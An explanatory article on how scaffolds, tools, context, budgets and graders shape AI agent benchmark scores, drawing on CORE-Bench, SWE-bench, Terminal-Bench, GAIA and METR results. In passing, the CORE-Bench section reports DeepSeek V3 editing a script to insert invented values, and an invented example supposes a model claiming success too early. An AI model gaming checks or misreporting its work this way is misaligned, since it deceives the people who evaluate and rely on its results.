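# Why the same AI model performs differently: scaffolding, tools, context, reliability and the task

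## What a score for an AI system measures

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it work on a task over many steps. The model is a trained network that takes in text or images and produces text. Its internal numbers, called weights, stay fixed while people use it. The model cannot open a file or run a program on its own. Separate software called the scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", sends the model a prompt, runs the commands it requests, passes back the results and determines when to stop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds for programming.

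Developers and outside testers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for grading each one. The result usually appears as a single percentage next to the name of a model. That made good sense when a test consisted of one question and one answer. For agents it leaves out a great deal. On one coding benchmark a change of scaffold alone moved OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (December 2025). Epoch AI is a research group that runs benchmarks and collects their results. (A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 50% is ten points, although it means a quarter more tasks solved.)

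### The parts of an agent

*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six jobs. The first is controlling what the model receives from the outside world, such as a web page as text or as a screenshot. The second is assembling the context, which is all the information available to the model at a given step. The third is calling the model repeatedly in a loop. The fourth is providing tools, which are the actions the harness lets the model take, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web. The fifth is storing files and notes that are needed beyond a single step. The sixth is checking, which includes validating outputs, enforcing permissions and recovering from errors.

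Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and developers usually pay by the token. A tester can set a token budget, which caps how many tokens an agent may use in one attempt. Limits on time or the number of steps serve a similar purpose.

### One run, from bug report to grade

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) gives an illustrative task in which a coding agent has to fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's Codex handles such requests, in enough detail to follow the agent from start to finish.

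Before anything runs, the test designer has written the bug report, picked the copy of the code, set up a machine and its limits, and written the tests that will grade the result.

The scaffold then builds the prompt. In Codex, the prompt includes general instructions, which OpenAI writes for particular models and ships with Codex. It also includes a list of tools with descriptions, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder. The bug report comes last. Whoever built or configured the scaffold decided all of this before the model made any choices.

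The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool. Here a sensible output would be a request to print the file that handles logins. The model chooses which file to open, but the builder decides whether it has a command for reading files, how that command is described and how long it may run. The scaffold executes the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which again either finishes or requests a tool. Over the next few rounds the model might read the login function, find that an empty string skips the check, edit the line and run the project's own tests. A single user request can involve hundreds of such rounds.

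The model keeps no memory between calls, so it depends on what the scaffold puts back into the prompt. The prompt grows at every step towards the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a process engineers call compaction. The scaffold's builder chooses the threshold and the method. If compaction drops the name of a failing test, the model will have to find it again or continue without it.

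Some decisions can belong to either the model or the scaffold. When a command fails, one scaffold will retry it automatically, while another will pass the error to the model and let it decide what to do next. From outside, both can look like the same persistent agent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this with an ownership map, which assigns each decision that matters to a run (retrying, removing duplicates, fetching the next page of results, submitting the answer) to the model or the scaffold. An automated procedure that worked from the scaffolds' source code got 13 or 14 of 15 such assignments right in each of three trials, and the one it kept missing was ambiguous.

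In Codex, a run ends when the model produces a message without a tool request, so the model's output determines when it stops. Testers also add their own stopping rules, such as time limits. If the agent reaches a time limit with the fix half written, the outcome depends at least as much on the limit as on the model.

The result is then graded, and the model has no part in this step. The agent may say in its last message that the bug is fixed, but the usual grader ignores the message and runs the code. In Anthropic's example, two tests check that the system rejects an empty password and a missing one. The test's author could also have another model rate the quality of the code, or require that the agent ran the tests before finishing, and each addition would change which agents pass. Graders can also be wrong. Anthropic describes an audit of one benchmark in which the instructions asked for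 a script without naming a location for it, but the tests looked for it in one particular place, so a good agent could fail.

### Three benchmarks

SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report or feature request from a public Python project, along with the project's code, and requires a patch that resolves it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built 2,294 such tasks from 12 projects. To pass, a patch must make at least one failing test pass without breaking the tests of older functions, typically about 50 tests. Most published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called this subset increasingly contaminated, meaning that its material has entered models' training data, and recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro.

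In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at a computer's command line. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes each task as an instruction, a prepared software environment and a test script. The agent might be asked, for example, to build the Linux kernel from its source code.

GAIA (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) consists of questions that are simple but tedious for people and that need web browsing, files or other tools. In one example, the system must find the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial on a US government website. The answer is 90, and the grader accepts only a near-exact match.

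### What goes into the number

The run above suggests writing a score as a function of everything that shaped it:

$$S = f(M, H, T, C, B, D, G)$$

Here *M* is the model, *H* the scaffold (harness), *T* the tools, *C* the context, *B* the budget, *D* the task set and *G* the grader. Tools and context reach the model through the scaffold, so they are not fully separate from *H*, but they have their own letters because a tester can change either one on its own. The list is incomplete. For example, many testers reach a model through a company that hosts it, and Epoch AI found that scores varied with the host, sometimes because the host cut answers short or returned errors.

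*S* is most often pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over repeated attempts. If an agent tries 100 tasks five times each and succeeds in 310 of the 500 attempts, its pass@1 is 62%. Averaging matters because the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. But the average doesn't show how consistent an agent is. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50%, and so does one with a 50% chance of solving each task. These agents get different scores on pass@k, which counts tasks where at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which counts tasks where all *k* do.

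A percentage also means little to someone who does not know the tasks. The time horizon, a measure associated with the evaluation group METR, instead gives the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long people take to do the task, and the prediction comes from a curve fitted to the agent's results.

The original SWE-bench experiments show how much one letter can do. They did not use an agent loop: the researchers pasted a selection of files into a single prompt and took whatever patch came back. With files chosen by a keyword search, Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied exactly the files that the human programmers had edited, the figure was 4.8%, and when they trimmed those files to the neighbourhood of the human edits it reached 5.9%. Model, tasks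 and tests were the same throughout; only *C* changed, and the score tripled. More context was not better, either. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens brought in more of the right files and lowered the score to 1.22%. (These are scores from 2023. Models passed 80% on the Verified subset within a few years.)

Even the set of tasks can vary under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. Epoch AI used 484 in its own runs, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and reset the time and hardware limits for version 4.0 in 2026. They now number versions so that testers know what to redo after an update. Testers must run the agents again if the first digit changes and regrade old runs if the second changes,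 but old results remain valid if only the third changes.

A published score usually comes with only two of the seven letters, the model and the name of the benchmark. The example command for running Terminal-Bench includes more, with separate settings for the version of the task set, the service that supplies the machine, the scaffold, the model and the number of attempts. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the scaffold, model, accuracy and cost of each run. With the same scaffold on GAIA, Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% for $666 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for $122. Accuracy alone would not show that the run scoring 0.6 points higher cost more than five times as much.

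*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) rated benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of test. No agent benchmark paper disclosed costs. None fully specified its harness either, mostly because the papers pointed to software environments that their owners can later change. The exact averages deserve little weight because the study was a small pilot and its authors doubt that the scale they devised is the right one, but the finding about costs doesn't depend on the scale.

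### When the better model depends on the scaffold

Scaffolds can change how models rank through interactions, where the effect of the scaffold depends on the model inside it. If a good scaffold added the same number of points to every model, the ranking would hardly change. In an invented example with two models and two scaffolds, the plain scaffold lets the model stop at any point, and the checking scaffold makes it run the tests before it finishes.

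| Pass@1 (invented) | Plain scaffold | Checking scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 58% |
| Model B | 44% | 66% |

Model A leads by 6 points in the plain scaffold and trails by 8 in the checking one. Perhaps model B writes good code but tends to report success too early, so a compulsory test run saves many of its attempts, while model A was already checking its work. The checking scaffold adds 8 points to A and 22 to B, and the size of the interaction is the difference between those gains, 14 points. With no interaction, B would also have gained 8 points, reaching 52%, and A would still be ahead. Interactions don't always reverse a ranking. For example, if B had started at 30% and gained 22 points, it would have stayed behind. When they do reverse it, which model is better depends on the scaffold.

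Real reversals, where changing the scaffold changes which model scores higher, are harder to establish. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with each pairing of model and scaffold attempting every task twice. GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 by 55.0% to 52.5% in the barest scaffold but lost by 63.5% to 65.5% in the most elaborate one. Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by between 8.5 and 13 points, whereas changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 5 at most. They count six reversals out of nine possible comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200, and the rest involve leads small enough for luck to play a part. Scaffolds also mattered more than models partly because Zhang and colleagues chose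 models that were already close together on a public ranking, and scaffolds that ranged from minimal to full. They acknowledge this, and limit their thesis to long tasks and models of similar ability.

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard contains a reversal with wider gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by 70.7% to 66.3% in Google's own scaffold, Gemini CLI, but trails it by 70.3% to 74.4% in Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's developers. Each score has a margin of error of a little under 3 points. The difference between the two models changes by 8.5 points from one scaffold to the other, with a margin of about 5.6 if the four errors are independent, so the change is probably real, though the evidence is not conclusive. Scaffolds do not always matter this much. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) found, across 12 models and five scaffolds, that the choice of model made more difference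 than the choice of scaffold on everyday tasks.

### Three questions that share one number

People read the same percentage as an answer to quite different questions, and each calls for a different test.

Someone worried about what AI could soon do, or hoping for it, wants to know what a model can do at best. That takes elicitation, the work of setting up a model so that a test shows the most it can do: a scaffold that suits it, a generous budget, the right connection to the developer's servers. The last item sounds trivial, yet the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 points on a customer-service benchmark between two ways of connecting to its model. A low score after poor elicitation is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. For this purpose Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code, and a single standard scaffold for comparing models with one another. The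 standard scaffold keeps a comparison from turning into a contest between engineers, though as the invented table shows, it may still suit one model better than another. Epoch's ranking for Terminal-Bench keeps only the best pairing of model and scaffold for each model, which brings it closer to a measure of the best case. (Picking the highest of several noisy results also picks up some luck.)

A company choosing a product cares less about a system's best result than about its average result with the scaffold, tools and spending limit its staff will have. For this purpose, the score should include the scaffold's effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2. A firm about to buy Codex should look at the 83.4%, even if a researcher comparing GPT-5.5 with a rival would prefer the score from Terminus 2, the shared scaffold. Zhang and colleagues argue that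 a score is well defined only when read as a measure of the model and scaffold together.

A score measures usefulness in a real job only indirectly, because the test tasks may not resemble the job and the grading criteria may not match what the user wants. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that an agent can show an ability in the laboratory and still run into limits in a specific use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code). A score can also understate usefulness. On a flight-booking task in a simulated customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's author had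 planned for, but the grader marked it as a failure.

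## CORE-Bench: one model whose score nearly doubled in another scaffold

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper using the paper's code and data. In late November 2025, a team at Princeton University released a score of 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. About a week later, the model had scored 78% with the same papers and automatic grader but a different scaffold.

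The papers come from computer science, social science and medicine, and the public test set has 45 of them. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* describes the hardest of three levels, where the agent has to install the code's software libraries, run the code, read the output and figures, and answer questions about them. The agent writes its answers to a file, and the labels and value types must match a specification exactly. So an agent that understands a paper can still fail because an outdated library won't install or because the agent wrote a number as text.

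### How the Princeton leaderboard works

The Princeton team runs CORE-Bench as part of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). It built HAL because published scores rarely allowed a fair comparison of models. Only two of the nine benchmarks it picked had ever been run with the same scaffold on four or more of the models it wanted to compare.

HAL's first full round covered nine models on those nine benchmarks, which span coding, web browsing, science and customer service. It comprised 21,730 task attempts and cost about $40,000. Because of the expense, the team ran most agents only once per benchmark. HAL's software works with any scaffold that accepts a task and returns an answer. It passes requests to models from different companies and records every call and its price. One pass through CORE-Bench cost $412 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $13 with DeepSeek V3.1 in the same scaffold.

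For most benchmarks, the team used a scaffold that earlier researchers had built for that kind of task. For CORE-Bench, it used CORE-Agent, whose prompts direct the model towards reproducing papers. The team also wrote a general-purpose scaffold, the HAL Generalist Agent, which offers the same tools on every benchmark: web search and browsing, Python, a command line, a file editor and a model that reads images. It makes the model plan every four steps and stops it after 200 steps.

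### From 42% to 78%

In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 solved 19 of the 45 papers. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then sent the team a scaffold built around Claude Code, in which the model solved 35. The team spent three days checking his results, and Sayash Kapoor, one of its leaders, announced them on December 3 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Higher spending doesn't explain the gain, because the Claude Code run cost $87 and the CORE-Agent run cost $169 by HAL's accounting, which ignores discounts for repeated text.

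Carlini also submitted runs with three older Claude models. In the table, "high reasoning" means the model could use more tokens to work through a problem.

| Model | CORE-Agent | CORE-Agent, high reasoning | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 77.8% |

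Each score comes from a single run, and each paper counts for 2.2 points. Treating the papers as independent gives a rough margin of error of about 20 points for the difference between two runs. Opus 4.5's 36-point gain far exceeds that margin. Opus 4.1's 9-point loss is well within it and may be luck, and the gains for the two Sonnet models are close to the margin or below it.

The table also shows a much larger ranking reversal than those on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. Opus 4.5 trails the older Opus 4.1 by 9 points in CORE-Agent but leads it by 36 in Claude Code. A 44-point swing is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 45 papers.

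### From 78% to 95%

Carlini had also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers. When the team built the benchmark, it ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range where a fourth run should usually land. For three runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual formula is

$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\, s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}}$$

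If the runs give 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, then $s$ is 0.01 and the grader accepts anything from about 0.77 to 0.87. But some code returns the same number every time, so $s$ is zero, the interval shrinks to a single point, and the grader rejects an answer that differs only by rounding in the last decimal place. Other tasks had vague questions, and the grader rejected answers based on reasonable readings of them.

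These problems affected eight tasks. The team read the answers from Opus 4.5 and marked all eight correct. It also dropped a ninth task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works. That brought the score to 95%, with two failures left. (The published counts are off by one. Accepting eight of the ten failures and dropping another would leave one, so perhaps one of the eight had already passed.)

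The scaffold does not explain the whole gap between 42% and 95%, because the leaderboard still shows CORE-Agent's uncorrected score from the automatic grader. Even if CORE-Agent lost all eight of those tasks only because of grading errors, correcting them would raise its score to 27 of 44, or 61%, which is still 34 points lower.

The errors had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough to encounter them. Opus 4.5 often reached a correct answer by a slightly different method than the team had expected. In the Claude Code run, most of the ten recorded failures were caused by errors in the benchmark. Kapoor concludes that automatic grading worked up to about 80% and that a person had to grade the rest.

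All the reported corrections turned failures into passes, but passes can also be wrong. In earlier CORE-Agent runs, the team had found models taking shortcuts, such as DeepSeek V3 editing a script to insert invented values. The announcement doesn't mention a search for undeserved passes among the original 35.

The team declared the benchmark solved because a test with only two failures left can hardly separate good agents from better ones. It now planned to use a private set of other papers, which it had held back until an agent passed 80%. Reproducing papers in general is probably harder than CORE-Bench, because the team included only papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes and asked for only some of each paper's results.

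### What could explain the jump

The team showed that replacing the scaffold raised the score, but not which part of the scaffold was responsible, because CORE-Agent and Claude Code differ in many ways. Kapoor writes that the team is unsure and offers two guesses. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

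Logs from earlier models give some idea of where a scaffold could matter during a run. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the team had a language model read transcripts from CORE-Agent and flag problems. Early in a run, the agent has to get the code working. Obstacles such as a library that would not install turned up in 40% of failed attempts and 11% of successful ones. Next it has to find its way around the files and recover from mistakes. Nearly every run included a failed use of a tool, whether or not it ended well, so avoiding errors altogether was not what separated success from failure. Runs in which the agent missed a file and then found it with a revised search succeeded 29% of the time, against 10% for the others. At the end comes the answer file, which had wrong labels or types in 63% of failures and 28% of successes. (A malformed file ought to fail, so the second figure suggests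 that the flags are noisy.)

A scaffold could keep a run from failing at any of these points, for instance by showing installation errors clearly or by checking the answer file before the agent stops. It is unknown whether Claude Code did so here. The logs predate Opus 4.5. The HAL team also points out that fixing one failure might only expose the next.

Neither of Kapoor's guesses fits all the numbers. If the benefit came only from tuning the 4.5 models, Sonnet 4 should not have gained 13 to 18 points in Claude Code, though with so few papers that gain might be luck. If CORE-Agent's instructions were holding Opus 4.5 back, the model should have done better in the HAL Generalist Agent, which adds very little instruction for each benchmark. HAL's results page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* shows that it did worse, at 33%. Both Princeton scaffolds use the same programming library, smolagents,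 so the weakness could lie there. It would help to run CORE-Agent without its detailed instructions, and to run another company's model in Claude Code. HAL's page for *Claude Code* lists only the four Claude models.

### A good scaffold or a bad one?

Saying that Claude Code nearly doubled the score treats CORE-Agent's 42% as normal, but it would be just as accurate to say that CORE-Agent nearly halved the score. We can't tell from two scores which description is better, and HAL's other comparisons show how easy it is to pick the wrong one.

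*SWE-bench Verified Mini* is a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. HAL's page for *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* lists scores of 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for editing code, and 34% in the HAL Generalist Agent. The page for *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)*, where "medium" is the reasoning setting, lists 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points higher in SWE-Agent, but the gap was larger for two other OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored 44% in SWE-Agent and 2% in the generalist scaffold, while o3 scored 46% and 0%, and the o3 run that scored 0% cost $586. Models that can fix nearly half of these bugs probably wouldn't fail on almost all of them just because they lacked a better code editor. More likely, something in the generalist scaffold worked badly with them. The HAL team describes such failures, including a scaffold that silently gives up when a provider rejects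 requests for coming too fast, which the grader then counts as a wrong answer.

On GAIA, Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% in the same generalist scaffold, the best result on the leaderboard. It scored only 30.9% in Open Deep Research, which Hugging Face built for research on the web, and that run cost two and a half times as much. Open Deep Research worked much better with GPT-5, which scored 62.8% in it, as HAL's page *HF Open Deep Research* shows. GPT-4.1 scored almost the same in both scaffolds, and *GAIA Benchmark* gives 50.3% in Open Deep Research and 49.7% in the generalist one. Claude Opus 4 without extra reasoning did better in Open Deep Research, scoring 57.6% there and only 30.3% in the generalist scaffold. How well a scaffold works seems to depend heavily on the model and task it is paired with.

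A high score can also be misleading. On TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service test, GPT-5 scored 52% in a scaffold from the benchmark's official code and 30% in the generalist scaffold. The team then discovered that the official scaffold's prompt contained worked examples taken from the test, and threw out the results, which had cost about $1,000.

CORE-Agent beat the generalist scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench, and Opus 4.1 set the previous record in it, so most likely it suited Opus 4.5 badly rather than being a bad scaffold in general. The new flagship model's score had hinted at this before Carlini wrote to the team, because it was lower than its predecessor's. Another well-matched scaffold might have done as well as Claude Code. Still, the 78% is much better evidence of what Opus 4.5 can do than the 42%, which may reflect only poor elicitation.

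### What a common scaffold measures

HAL's plan depended on models and scaffolds being only loosely coupled, so that one scaffold could be used to compare all the models. Without that assumption, the ranking is a poor guide for anyone who doesn't intend to use CORE-Agent. A laboratory that chose Opus 4.1 over Opus 4.5 because of those scores would have paid more than twice as much per run and, if it then used Claude Code, would have reproduced 16 fewer papers.

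Choosing a more neutral scaffold is hard because the choice can change which model scores higher. HAL tried two scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites. Every Claude model did better in Browser-Use, and every OpenAI model except GPT-4.1 did better in SeeAct. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in SeeAct (42% to 37%) but lower in Browser-Use (32% to 40%).

If each model runs in the scaffold that suits it best, scores again reflect engineers' work on the scaffolds as well as the models, and companies that make both have an advantage. Kapoor notes that a developer can train its model to work with its own scaffold, while independent builders have to keep adapting theirs to each new model. Zhang and colleagues accept either a single fixed scaffold, if the tester names it, or a grid of at least two models in at least two scaffolds, which shows whether a scaffold helps some models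 more than others. A grid multiplies the cost, and HAL had already skipped Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because the team expected the run to cost about $20,000.

A shared scaffold does not always hold models back. In September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, all scored between 96% and 97% in the same small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. After the CORE-Bench result, the HAL team said it was considering whether to look for scaffolds that suit particular models and ask outsiders to suggest good ones. According to Princeton University's *HAL* page, the team has since paused adding new models so that it can work on measuring agents' reliability.

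## When changing the scaffold changes little

On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in Princeton's CORE-Agent. In February 2026, METR tried the same model in Claude Code on its own tasks and found no benefit. METR takes most of its time-horizon measurements with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Some readers suspected that using these scaffolds made the results too low, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex.

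### Claude Code and Codex against general scaffolds

In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for strategic advice, several times in parallel to propose actions, and several more times to compare the proposals. It then carries out the highest-rated one. Codex is similar to ReAct but has a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also runs one main loop, but the model can start helper agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than ReAct or Triframe do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

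METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Preliminary measurements suggested that ReAct suited Opus better than Triframe did, and that Triframe suited GPT-5 better, so each product was compared with the stronger general scaffold for its model. The tester added messages about the remaining token budget, retried requests that timed out, and read transcripts from tasks where a product had done much worse than the general scaffold. In some of these tasks, the grader had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so the tester regraded them.

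METR used a bootstrap to check whether the differences could be due to chance. It repeatedly drew random samples from the original results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated both time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which somewhat favors Triframe, but the figure would have to be below about 2.5% to be significant by the usual standard.

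These percentages show how often one scaffold came out ahead, not by how much, so noise could still be masking a moderate difference, though a very large one is less likely. In earlier tests, METR also saw no major improvement from using Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, or Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Another possible problem was that Claude Code needed a larger token budget. Each model had the same budget in both scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of the budget, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

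METR also cautions that GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, might use Codex much better than GPT-5 does, though the tester doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would still be a big effect. METR adds that the adapted versions of both products were rough, and that an extra instruction not to give up early might have helped moderately.

The transcripts suggest one reason the products did no better. People mostly use them interactively, but in this test no user was there to respond. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan and found at the last step that its solution was poor, but still submitted it.

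### Small differences across several models

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the coding benchmark that OpenAI had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit.

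| Share of tasks solved | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Changing the scaffold made little difference to the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. Kimi K3's token use varied more than its accuracy, from 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent to half that in Pi.

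In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the scaffold moved each model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance with only 50 tasks. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

The figure for Goose is suspiciously low. With Qwen 3.6 Plus it is roughly 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of 18 turns, which is very little for software that keeps sending the history back to the model. Vats and Golev mention that differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may contribute. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) included the same two scaffolds and counted cached text for both. In that study, OpenCode used 0.8 to 3.7 times as many tokens per task as Goose, depending on the model.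 The tasks and models were different, but most of the 40-fold difference probably comes from how the tokens were counted.

Scaffolds can still change the cost a lot. With GPT-5.6 Sol in *Harness-Bench*, Nanobot cost three times as much as OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full. On BankerToolBench, a test of investment-banking work, scaffolds changed run time more than quality.

*Harness-Bench*, the largest of these grids, tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general tasks, mostly office and software work, scored with partial credit. For nine of the models, the best scaffold beat the worst by 5.0 to 9.5 points. Each combination ran only once per task, so comparing the best and worst of seven somewhat exaggerates the gap. Averaged over all models, five of the seven scaffolds scored within a point of one another. But partial credit hides some of the variation. GLM-5.3 averaged 68.6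 in Codex and 70.3 in OpenCode, yet it fully completed 22% of tasks in Codex and 36% in OpenCode.

### Larger differences in similar experiments

The tenth model in *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Experiments with stronger models have found large gaps too.

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four scaffolds on 67 office tasks that mix languages. GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.698 in Codex and 0.923 in Claude Code. The paper labels these scores Pass@1, but each is the best of up to three complete runs, so they are higher than a typical run's score. Taking the best of the three attempts on each task instead shrinks the gap for Opus from 0.225 to 0.141. Opus therefore failed some tasks in Codex that it could do there on another attempt.

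*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on the two easier levels of GAIA in three scaffolds: ReAct, one with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one in which the model writes a plan before it starts. Starace recorded predictions and an analysis plan before collecting data. On the second level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold.

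The 28-point gap leaves out many Claude runs that an error in Anthropic's web tool cut short, mainly in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. If the error struck more often on hard questions, leaving them out inflates the planning scaffolds' scores. The gap may also reflect the tools as much as the planning, because ReAct had a web browser while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and the clearest difference between them was a harmful effect of planning. On the easier level, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 22.6% when it had to write a full plan first, well below its scores in both other scaffolds.

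A more recent experiment is harder to explain away. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four shared scaffolds on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude Code and Codex with their makers' own models. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in OpenHands and 30% in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in Pi. The makers' own scaffolds were not reliably better than the shared ones. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Opus 5 on two of the three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

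### What a share of variance measures

Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36%. A factor that explains little of the variation can still matter in practice, since the models' average scores ranged from 88.5% to 97.1%.

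The shares are small because they are measured against the variation in single attempts. Each attempt scores 1 or 0, and a fraction $p = 0.939$ of them succeed, so the variance is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.057. The variance of the three models' average scores is about 0.0015, which is 2.6% of the total and close to the published figure. Most of the rest comes from differences in task difficulty and from a remainder of 65%. That remainder includes both luck and any tendency of a particular task to suit a particular pairing, which can't be separated with only one attempt per task.

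Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, found a much larger role for the scaffold. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. The scaffold and its interaction with the model made up about a quarter of the variance. But they averaged over the tasks before calculating it, so the differences between easy and hard tasks had already dropped out. Their method splits the average score $S_{mh}$ of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ into

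$$S_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

plus variation between runs. Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model is above or below it across all scaffolds, $\beta_h$ is the same for the scaffold across all models, and $\gamma_{mh}$ is whatever is special to the pairing. Squaring and adding up each kind of term gives its share. Applied to the published averages of three other experiments, without the variation between runs, the formula gives these shares:

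| Experiment | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues, three models | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Dan and colleagues, without Inkling | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues, three models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4 | 42% | 13% | 46% |

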